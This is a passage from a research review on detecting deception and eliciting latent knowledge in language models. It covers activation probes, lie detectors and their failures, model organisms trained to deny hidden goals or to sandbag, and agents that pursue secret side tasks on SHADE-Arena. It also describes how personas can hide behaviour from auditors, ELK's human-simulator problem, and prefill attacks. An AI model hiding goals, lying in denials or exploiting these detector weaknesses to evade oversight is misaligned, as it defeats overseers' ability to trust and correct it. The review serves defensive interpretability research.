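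The analogy also makes learning-based defenses look stronger than they are, because a deceptive model wouldn't choose at random when to misbehave, and new models trained in a similar way might become deceptive too. But a developer can observe the whole training process, while the defender in the game sees only the finished function. ARC points out that a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily find even the undetectable backdoor, and suggests that records of how a model was trained might give an overseer a similar advantage.

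## What does the gap imply for detecting deception?

An overseer most needs to read a model's activations when what the model says may be false. "Deception" usually implies an intention to mislead, which is hard to establish, so *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) studies *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. This includes a statement that happens to be true if the model believes it is false, but excludes misleading statements that the model believes are true.

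### Contextual and introspective falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for what a model believes. The fact may appear in the model's context, for instance in the output of a tool. The model may state the fact under neutral conditions and contradict it only under pressure. Or the model may have done well in training that required it to learn the fact.

A knowing falsehood is *contextual* if the evidence for the model's belief is in the context. For example, a coding agent might receive a report of failed tests and tell the user that every test passed. All others are *introspective*. If a model denies having a hidden goal, the conversation alone may not reveal whether the denial is a lie, because that depends on what the model learned in training.

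Only introspective falsehoods test whether an overseer can extract information that is missing from the text. Suppose two models answer the same question with identically worded denials, but only one has the goal it denies. A classifier that sees only the text must give both denials the same score, so its AUROC on such pairs is 0.5. A probe can do better because activations also depend on a model's weights. For a contextual falsehood, the full transcript contains enough information to identify it, so a good enough text classifier would not need the activations. A probe may still be useful in that case because it takes far less compute than having a second language model read the whole transcript.

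Text monitoring depends heavily on the reasoning that models write before they answer. In the December 3 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes growing concern at Anthropic that overseers will catch fewer problems this way as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this trend makes methods that inspect activations more urgent.

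### An early result and its threshold

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on pairs of prompts, one encouraging honesty and the other deception. They reported that the probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. On a role-playing dataset, it caught 96% of the lies at a threshold meant to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary responses.

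*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found a problem with the threshold. The probe scores each token and averages the scores over a response. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold should exceed the averages of 99% of ordinary responses. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and took the 99th percentile of their scores. With a corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies. The correction doesn't affect AUROC, but an overseer needs a threshold to act on a detector's scores.

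The early tests also relied on lies that a prompt had encouraged. The activations then encode the prompt as well as the lie, so a probe might respond to either. An overseer has more reason to worry about lies that a model learned to tell in training, which no instruction in the context would reveal.

### From prompted lies to trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared the two kinds of lie. For prompted lies, they took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again with one of 128 other prompts, 64 encouraging honesty and 64 encouraging lying. They tested 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and detection generally worked better on the more capable ones.

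For trained lies, they made 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. The organisms cover seven kinds of hidden behavior, such as giving wrong answers to maths questions in English or assuming that the user is a woman. To make an organism, the team wrote a prompt describing the behavior and recorded the base model's responses to it. GPT-5.5 edited the responses for consistency, and the team then finetuned the model on them without the prompt. The organisms mention the behavior in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers.

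The team tested two activation probes and a classifier that uses only output scores. The fact probe, which follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, is trained on true and false statements. The did-you-lie probe reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer when the model is asked whether it lied in its last message. The unrelated-questions classifier uses the pattern of output scores for "yes" and "no" across 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the possible lie.

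The table gives median scores on the two Qwen base models for prompted lies and on the organisms for trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that the detector flags and the share of honest answers that it doesn't flag. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
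| Fact probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fact probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies was close to chance, but it still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. Much of its failure therefore came from a bad threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary requests. The logic model that always answered YES had the same problem.

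The detectors also failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a prompt, without finetuning. The fact probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still near chance in balanced accuracy, so they couldn't detect this style of lying even when a prompt caused it. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that finetuning weakened it on the trained organisms.

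### Ceiling probes

When a probe fails on a new kind of lie, the activations may lack information it could use, or the probe may have learned from the wrong examples. A *ceiling probe* helps distinguish these explanations. Researchers train a fresh probe on half of the dataset where the original probe failed, then test it on the other half. If the fresh probe does well, the labels were extractable from the activations and the original probe failed to transfer.

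In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) applied this method to Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and four datasets of lies. Probes trained on direct lies from other sources had average AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, while the ceiling probes averaged 0.93. Most of the transferred probes used activations from the response itself, whereas the ceiling probes used activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. The fairest comparison is with the one transferred probe that also used the follow-up question, which averaged 0.41.

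In one dataset, models deny knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. At the deeper of two layers, the transferred follow-up probe had an AUROC of 0.12 and the ceiling probe 0.95. Reversing the transferred probe's scores would raise its AUROC to 0.88. The activations clearly distinguished lies from honest answers, but in the opposite direction from the one the probe had learned. An overseer without labels for these lies could not tell that the scores needed reversing.

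A probe with more capacity doesn't necessarily help with such a failure. Quadratic probes did worse than logistic regression on Mistral, averaging 0.42 compared with 0.47. Moustafa and colleagues also found that SAE features worked about as well as the raw activations on Gemma 2.

A ceiling can be misleadingly high because a fresh probe can use anything that correlates with the labels in that dataset, including the topic or wording of the questions. A classifier trained on the text alone would reveal this. A ceiling can also be too low if some labels are wrong. The lowest ceilings on Mistral, 0.75 and 0.82, came from multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. When Cooney and colleagues checked answers that Llama 3.3 70B had given in the same kind of test, their automated reviewer disagreed with 34% of the labels that marked an answer as a lie, and no probe should be able to predict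 such labels reliably.

Hidden-goal organisms would need a more careful test. All of one organism's lies concern the same goal, so a fresh probe could score perfectly by detecting the question's subject. Training the ceiling probe on some organisms and testing it on others would avoid this.

### Larger probes and more examples

If transfer is the problem, a wider range of training examples might solve it. Hollinsworth and colleagues built FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Its lies are contextual or concern well-known facts, so the labels don't depend on which model the probe reads. Most transcripts take an existing conversation with an honest or deceptive answer and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply may be "Yes" or "No" in either case, so neither word is a reliable sign of lying. The researchers estimate that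 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

They trained four kinds of probe, all using the same six layers. The simplest averages the scores of six linear probes, each reading the last token at one layer. The *axial probe*, which makes the fewest assumptions about how activations represent a property, is a small transformer. It attends across the tokens of the final exchange and then across the layers, so it can combine information from different tokens and layers. For a 27-billion-parameter organism, the linear probes have about 31,000 trained parameters in total and the axial probe has 7.6 million.

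To score a response, the team usually adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and runs the probe twice, once with "Yes." filled in as the answer and once with "No." The score is the difference between the two outputs, so anything in the conversation that shifts both equally cancels out.

The probes worked well on AI agents that pursued a secret task alongside the user's task. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitoring the agents' actions. The difference was larger when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless steps. Of the steps one agent took after the secret task began, a probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more than a Kimi K3 monitor did.

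But the comparison may favor the probes, because the agents received the secret task in their system prompt, which the monitors couldn't see. The agents' activations depend on that prompt, so a probe could pick up traces of the instruction itself. A model that had acquired a harmful goal in training would have no such instruction in its context.

### Do the probes catch introspective lies?

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran three tests of introspective falsehoods. In one, they asked multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten neutral trials, then gave it a hint that could change its answer. The probe had to tell changed answers from unchanged ones without seeing the model's reasoning. With a threshold set in advance on other data, the axial probe flagged 53% to 97% of the changed answers and up to 7% of the unchanged ones on most of the larger models. On the two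 smallest models, the axial probe and another probe that used many tokens also flagged 20% to 97% of the unchanged answers.

The second test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. In models with at least 9 billion parameters, all four probes separated false answers from true ones with AUROCs of at least 0.98 when they used the follow-up question. The test included only answers that a judge model rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers.

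In both tests, a knowledgeable reader could learn a good deal from the text. A monitor that knows the correct answer to a multiple-choice question could often guess when a hint had changed the model's answer. For the political questions, the judge produced the labels by reading the text. The activations add usable information for an overseer whose text monitor shares the model's gaps or censorship, but not necessarily for one with a better monitor.

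The third test, on hidden goals, comes closer to the case of two identical denials. In one comparison, two organisms denied having a goal that only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, the axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

The main experiment used eight organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. For each organism, the team trained a new probe on its activations for the FIBS transcripts, which didn't include the organism's denials. The probe then had to distinguish the organism's denials of its own goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have. The table also gives results for *self-report*, which measures how strongly the organism's output scores favored "No" over "Yes" as the answer to "Did you respond truthfully?"

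| Organism's hidden behavior | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies caught, axial probe | Lies caught, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Underperforms at maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
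| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Promotes a cloud provider | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |

The last two columns show the share of lies above a threshold that flags at most 2% of honest denials.

The axial probe scored above 0.6 on all eight organisms, so its scores must depend on differences between the models. The lies and the honest denials are about different goals, so a probe could separate them on one organism just by giving higher scores to denials of certain goals. But a denial that is a lie for one organism is honest for most of the others, so such a probe would score above 0.5 on some organisms and below 0.5 on others, averaging about 0.5.

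A high AUROC can still leave an overseer with a weak detector. The probe caught a median of 40% of lies. Suppose a detector caught 40% of lies and flagged 2% of honest denials. If one denial in a thousand were a lie, about 98% of the denials it flagged would be honest. An unflagged denial is also only weak evidence of honesty. An overseer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain goal, and sees one unflagged denial, should lower that chance only to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.98), or 38%. An auditor can ask many questions about the same goal, but a probe that misses one lie is likely to miss similar ones. The thresholds also came from each organism's own honest denials, which an overseer couldn't identify in advance.

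### What changed between the two studies?

Cooney and colleagues concluded that lie detectors couldn't support confident claims about a model's beliefs. A few months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues had much better scores on mostly the same organisms. Part of the difference is the metric. The did-you-lie probe's balanced accuracy of 0.65 goes with an AUROC of 0.75. In a direct comparison on the seven shared behaviors, the axial probe's median AUROC was 0.94. Several other things differed too:

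| | Did-you-lie probe | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The organism's own honest and false answers about which country a city is in | FIBS |
| Capacity | At most a network with two layers | A small transformer |
| Span | One layer, one token | Six layers, all tokens in the final exchange |
| Question | Asks whether the model lied | None in this comparison |
| Honest cases | Answers to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | Denials of goals the organism doesn't have |

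To measure the effect of the probe's design, Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS. Their median AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across the four deeper layers, so capacity and span together account for 0.09 to 0.21 of AUROC, depending on the layer. At the best layer, they explain about half of the 0.19 difference between the studies. That leaves the other half to the training data, the question and the choice of cases, whose effects the study doesn't separate.

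In this comparison, the context still included the organism's written reasoning, which contains the hidden goal. These lies are contextual by Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, and some of the 0.94 may come from what the model had written. When the team removed the reasoning and added the follow-up question, as in the table of eight organisms, the axial probe's median was 0.91.

With a follow-up question, the probe's design hardly mattered. The medians for all four kinds were between 0.89 and 0.91, and the averaged linear probes reached 0.90. This is plausibly because answering the question requires the model to gather the relevant information at the last token, where a linear probe can use it. A wide span would matter more when the overseer reads a statement without asking about it. It also mattered for one large agent even with a question. For Kimi K3 on SHADE-Arena, the two probes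 that combine tokens and layers had AUROCs of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the averaged linear probes.

More training data also helped the probes, which were still improving on SHADE-Arena at the full training set of about 153,000 transcripts. Drawing the same number of transcripts from more sources made little difference in most comparisons.

Both teams left out unclear cases that an overseer would face, which probably made the task easier. They kept a lie only if the written reasoning revealed the hidden goal, and Hollinsworth and colleagues also dropped honest denials if the reasoning suggested otherwise.

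### The model's own output scores

On the eight organisms, self-report did about as well as the axial probe. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe, and it caught 39% of lies at the 2% threshold, compared with 40%. Self-report needs no training data, only a question and access to the model's output scores. An overseer who saw only "Yes" or "No" would miss most of the information in those scores, but one who can see them gains little on average from the probe.

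This result fits the argument that a model's later layers also extract information from its activations. The follow-up question makes the information relevant to the answer, so those layers use it and some of it reaches the output. The result depends heavily on the choice of question. The unrelated-questions classifier also relied on output scores, but its AUROC on trained lies was only 0.62.

The medians don't show how much results varied between organisms. For the two organisms with a belief about the user's gender, self-report was much better than the probe. For the one that flatters Anthropic researchers, self-report caught 7% of lies and the probe caught 42%. The two detectors evidently miss different lies, so an overseer might do better by combining them. Probes had a clearer advantage in other tests. On the political questions, self-report had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.96 on Qwen models,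 while the probes had AUROCs of 0.98 or more on all but the smallest model. In the agent tests, the best probe flagged more harmful steps than self-report at the same false-alarm rate.

Training a model against a detector can weaken the detector, a possibility that Cooney and colleagues left for later work.

### What did the model believe?

All these scores assume that the labeled lies are lies. A model finetuned to say that the sky is green may still believe that it is blue. But it may have come to believe that the sky is green, or learned to produce the sentence without representing it as true or false. A detector that doesn't flag the sentence in either of the last two cases hasn't missed a lie.

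Cooney and colleagues point out that verifying beliefs is circular. To show that a test case is a lie, researchers must show that the model believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. Test sets therefore contain only lies that some method can detect. In both studies of trained organisms, that method was reading the model's reasoning. This helps explain why GPT-5.5 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 when it judged the organisms with their reasoning in view. It also means the organisms provide little evidence about a model that never writes down what it believes, which is the situation that worries Lindsey.

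The written reasoning might not reflect a belief either, because the organisms' training included examples of such reasoning. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested whether the supposed beliefs affected new tasks. For instance, they asked the gender organisms to translate a sentence about the speaker's day into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The organisms made from Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained belief in 78% of such cases. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

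The evidence is weaker for earlier model organisms. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The developers of one set wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). Asking a model about itself doesn't settle the question, because it can confess falsely. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four hidden behaviors on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

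### The maths organism

The maths organism shows how hard it is to interpret a detector's failure. The axial probe's AUROC on the organism's denials was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, in a conversation without maths, the organism may not believe it has the hidden goal. It also tends to reason that it is "trained to" underperform, rather than that it does underperform, and this wording may affect the probe's output.

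They then placed a math question and the organism's deliberately wrong answer before the denial. The AUROC rose to 0.93, which they take as evidence that the probe works once the model believes it has the goal. But the wrong answer puts evidence of the lie in the transcript. The researchers used a language model to confirm the hidden behavior from the text of each answer, so a text monitor could have found it too. The score may therefore have risen because the probe was detecting a contextual lie rather than an introspective one.

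Another result suggests that missing belief isn't the whole explanation. Given the same denials without the example, an Activation Oracle had an AUROC of 0.80. The oracle had access to every layer and token, far more than the probe did. So even if the organism's belief was weak, its activations contained information about which denials were false, and the probe had failed to extract it.

### Beliefs that depend on the persona

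A model may also hold a belief in one setting and not in another. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own organism, the eighth in the table, to recommend a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs when its system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. It did so on 158 of 159 questions about AI chips. It never recommended Bird Labs when the prompt identified the user as a free-tier customer. It denied having the goal in both settings.

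At the same threshold, the axial probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona believes it has no hidden goal, in which case the probe was right not to flag its denials. The AUROC for free users was still 0.745, so the activations may have contained some trace of the goal.

A correct reading of the free-tier persona could still give an overseer false confidence that the model is safe. The weights were the same in both settings, and changing one line of the prompt brought the behavior back. Auditors who never included that line would see the model deny the goal, and the probe would indicate that it believed its denial. A lie detector can assess only the beliefs that are active when it runs, so auditors also have to find the settings in which a harmful persona appears.

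### False statements that aren't lies

If a model sincerely believes something false, it isn't lying when it says so, and there is no lie to detect. The "fanatics" in the title of Haralambiev's paper are models of this kind. Even a perfect belief detector would report that the model's false statement matched its belief. Some role-playing prompts may have the same effect for the length of a conversation, which is why Cooney and colleagues treat their set of prompted lies mainly as a way to compare detectors.

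A model could also have a harmful goal without knowing it. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train such a model, and it would honestly deny having the goal. In both cases, the overseer has to look directly for the false claim or the harmful behavior. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work from 2026 that already does this, using probes to detect reward hacking in programming tasks, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. The code shows whether a program cheats its tests, so the labels for such a probe don't depend on what the model believes.

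## What does the gap imply for eliciting latent knowledge?

Researchers could score the lie detectors in the previous section because they knew, or thought they knew, which statements were false. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report the knowledge it encodes when nobody can check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, set out the problem.

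### The diamond and the camera

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

Some actions lead to footage that looks reassuring even though the diamond is gone, because a thief has tampered with the camera or left a fake. To predict this footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way. Its activations then contain the fact people most want to know, but people see only the footage.

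An obvious remedy is to train a *reporter*, a reader that takes the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train it on scenes people can label with confidence and hope it also answers honestly about scenes people can't follow.

At least two reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the scene into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage to infer what a person who saw them would believe. The two disagree only when the footage would fool people, in which case the translator answers "No" and the simulator answers "Yes".

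The losses are identical if people label every training scene correctly, but if they mislabel even a few, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. The simulator is also one of many possible rivals. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that when translation is complicated, a reporter may learn to answer from the predictor's input by some other reasoning of its own.

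### Four readers and two labels

Suppose the predictor's activations store two bits. The first, t, is 1 if the diamond is in the vault, and the second, c, is 1 if the camera shows it there. In every scene that people can label, the two bits are equal.

| Scene | t | c | Translator (t) | Simulator (c) | t and c | t or c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, labeled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
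| Obvious theft, labeled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden theft, unlabeled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Diamond safe but missing from footage, unlabeled | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four readers are correct on every labeled scene, including held-out ones, and more scenes of the same kind will never distinguish them. If training selects any reader other than the translator, that reader will fail to transfer, and nobody can supply the labels that would reveal the failure.

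A larger reader family doesn't help. Linear probes can already express all four readers in the table. Suppose the activations store ten bits that always agree in labeled scenes. The bits can form 1,024 patterns, but the labels give the answer for only two, so a family that contains every function of the ten bits has 2^1022 readers that fit the labels perfectly. The family must include the translator, but enlarging it further only adds other readers that fit the labels. V-information doesn't reveal the problem either, because it could be a full bit for the hidden thefts and safe scenes together, whichever reader training selects.

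Training has to select one of them. A linear probe's score is w₁t + w₂c + b, which equals w₁ + w₂ + b for every safe scene and b for every obvious theft, so the labels constrain only the sum of the two weights. Researchers usually also penalize the squares of the weights, which determines how training divides that sum. If the model stores both bits at the same size, the weights are equal, and a hidden theft falls exactly on the threshold.

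If the model instead stores c at twice the size, as 0 or 2, the penalty favors using c, because c can then change the score by the same amount with a smaller weight. Suppose the total effect of the two bits is 10 and b is −5. The best weights are 2 for t and 4 for c, so a hidden theft scores 4 × 2 − 5 = 3, and the probe assigns a 95% probability to the diamond being safe. If the model stores t at twice the size instead, the same theft scores −3 and the probability falls to 5%. Whether a simple probe behaves like the translator or the simulator thus depends on which property the model stores at the larger scale.

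### Penalizing the simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a training method that would work however the predictor represented the world. They proposed methods and, for each one, looked for a possible world in which it would fail. To keep these worlds simple, they imagined that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities.

One option was to get better labels by having someone operate the vault, try to fool other people and then record what really happened. These labels would rule out a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that draws the best conclusion anyone could reach using human concepts. That reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics no person understands.

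Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding penalties (regularizers) to the training loss that would favor the translator even if both reporters fit every label.

A *complexity* penalty might work because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But those definitions can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on people. If the predictor reasons about atoms or fields, even a definition of "person in the room" may be very long. For a large enough predictor, the simulator is simpler than the translator.

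A *speed* penalty is meant to favor the translator, which can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to infer a belief from the footage. The counterexample is again a huge predictor. If people's reasoning about the training scenes is fairly easy to imitate, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, while the translator may have to read a large share of the predictor's 10^13 variables. The researchers were less sure of this counterexample, because some inferences are extremely hard, and a clever choice of training scenes might make imitation take more computation than translation.

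"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing reporters that wait for the later steps of the predictor's computation, since the simulator needs the finished footage. In the paper's counterexample, a thief rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. A reporter can establish early on that people will believe the diamond is safe, before the predictor has settled whether the thief takes it. A reporter that stops there is faster than the translator, so the penalty favors it, even though it will report that the diamond is safe when the thief has taken it.

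A *consistency* penalty compares answers about many scenes. If tampering occurs in two nearly identical scenes but people can see it in only one, the simulator reports tampering in that scene and denies it in the other, which looks suspicious. But a reporter could learn to give whatever answers would look consistent to people. With a large predictor, this might still take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight".

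*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. None of the penalties it considers met its standard of working in the worst case, and it reports that Christiano put the chance that such a solution exists at perhaps 50%. The counterexamples mostly need a predictor whose concepts are very different from human ones. If a model represents "the diamond is in the vault" as a single direction, the translator is a linear probe, which is simpler and faster than any simulation of a person. How often models represent facts this way is an empirical question.

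### Looking for truth without labels

One early approach avoided human labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". A linear probe reads the activations for each version and outputs p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the two answers are true. Training minimizes the average of

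loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from always outputting one half.

On ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but didn't lower CCS's accuracy. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the team used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

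Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that nothing in the loss is specific to truth. Let h be any yes-or-no property of the question. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of its probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes matched Alice's opinion and not the review. They note that these probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the word in the answer.

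They concluded that such methods find whichever feature is most prominent, much like the linear probe in the two-bit example. They also expect more consistency rules won't help, because a language model can represent what people believe, and those beliefs can be consistent too. A human simulator would pass the same checks as a direct translator.

### Quirky models

Probes do better with labels for the easy cases. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, finetuned eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 datasets. The models answered correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made systematic errors if it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for instance, the sum treated as correct for Bob was the true sum with its first digit raised by one.

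The main test imitates the ELK problem. The team trained linear probes only on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and tested them on Bob's questions from the hardest quarter. For addition, difficulty meant the size of the smaller number. The truth and the model's answer are the same on Alice's easy questions, so a probe might learn to track either, but they often differ on Bob's questions.

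The best probes trained on easy questions had an average AUROC of 0.79 for the truth about Bob's hard questions. This recovered 75% of the gap between probes that learned Bob's wrong answers (0.53) and probes that learned the truth from Alice's activations (0.87). Probes trained on true labels for Bob's own questions scored 0.86, so the truth was almost as easy to extract in Bob's contexts as in Alice's. Most of the remaining shortfall therefore arose because training on easy questions didn't find the best linear probe, rather than because no linear probe could do better.

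Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the model's answers were wrong, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answers instead. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which the probes did nearly as well as at their best layer. They could choose this layer using only the labeled training cases.

CCS recovered 54% of the difference when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. CCS is unsupervised, and its main attraction was that it could learn from hard, unlabeled questions, but here including them made it perform worse.

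Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without recovering the right ones. They recorded how the probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question that produced an unusual pattern. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. An overseer could use it to get a warning without having to choose between the translator and the simulator, but would still have to find out what was wrong.

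### Asking in a different way

An overseer could also try to get the model to reveal its knowledge in words. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared this with reading activations. They trained models to use a secret but deny having it. The secret was a word the model gave hints about, an instruction written in Base64 (a simple text encoding), or the user's gender. A smaller model, acting as an auditor, then guessed the secret from a conversation, with or without extra evidence.

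Evidence from the logit lens and SAEs generally helped the auditor when the model was doing ordinary tasks that required the secret. When someone asked about the secret directly, the best methods used no activations. In a *prefill attack*, the overseer writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model completes it. Another method has the model write the user's next message. Both had success rates above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Finetuning had strongly suppressed the English form of the secret word, and none of the methods worked well for it.

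Activation readers did worse on the direct questions partly because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret from its weights, which leaves little in its activations to read.

The results also depended on how the researchers trained the secret-keeping models. For an earlier draft, they trained two of the three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. Those models' activations were generally biased toward the secret, which made methods for reading activations look unrealistically effective at recovering the secret word. This bias resembles the traces of narrow finetuning that other researchers found in activations on random web text.

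Censored models are a more natural test, because nobody trained them for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used 90 questions on subjects that Chinese developers train their models to answer falsely or evasively, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answered correctly, so they had at least some of the knowledge. The researchers compiled more than 1,500 reference facts from answers by the uncensored model GPT-4.1-mini and checked the facts with another model.

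The most reliable methods were removing the chat format, showing the model other questions with their answers, and finetuning it to be honest about unrelated subjects. Over ten answers to each question, honesty finetuning raised the share of facts that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed from 26% to 73%. The finetuning data didn't cover the censored subjects, so the model must already have had the facts. The first two methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method eliminated false answers.

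Some of these methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest, since examples from random chats and finetuning on an ordinary chat dataset also helped. Having the model write the user's next message was very effective on the secret-keeping models but made answers less honest here, so an overseer can't assume that a method that works on one kind of concealment will work on another.

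Activations added little to what the models could be made to say. When the researchers showed a censored model its own answers as if another model had written them, it judged their accuracy nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Linear lie probes were an alternative that took less compute, and SAEs didn't clearly help. Casademunt and colleagues also describe work that finetunes models to admit deception or to adopt an always-honest persona. Split personality training, by Dietz and colleagues, uses an alternate personality to reveal a model's latent knowledge.

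*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) combines activation reading with steering. It looks for SAE features that distinguish the correct answer from the alternatives, keeps those that make the model more likely to give the correct answer, and adds their directions to the activations. On three benchmarks, including one with quirky models, the steered models gave the correct answer 80% to 87% of the time, compared with 66% to 81% for CCS. But the algorithm needs the correct answer as an input, which an overseer doesn't have in the hard case. Trying every candidate answer wouldn't obviously help, because the method searches for directions that favor whichever answer it is given.

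Prompting and finetuning could also produce either a translator or a simulator. The reporter in the diamond example is a network that developers finetune to answer questions. A model finetuned to be honest on questions people can check might learn either to say what is true or to say what a careful person would believe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how strong its oversight is, then asking it in deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. That requires the model to extrapolate from real evaluators to one that never took part in its training.

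### Do these results reach the hard case?

Christiano and colleagues describe an optimistic view in which training on questions people can answer is enough in practice. Evidence since 2021 gives this view some support. Mallen and colleagues' probes mostly followed the truth on questions that were harder than those in training and that the model answered wrongly. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that "lie detection may be a surprisingly easy problem." Mallen and colleagues also note that a method can be useful without being more accurate than the model or its human supervisors, as long as it makes different mistakes.

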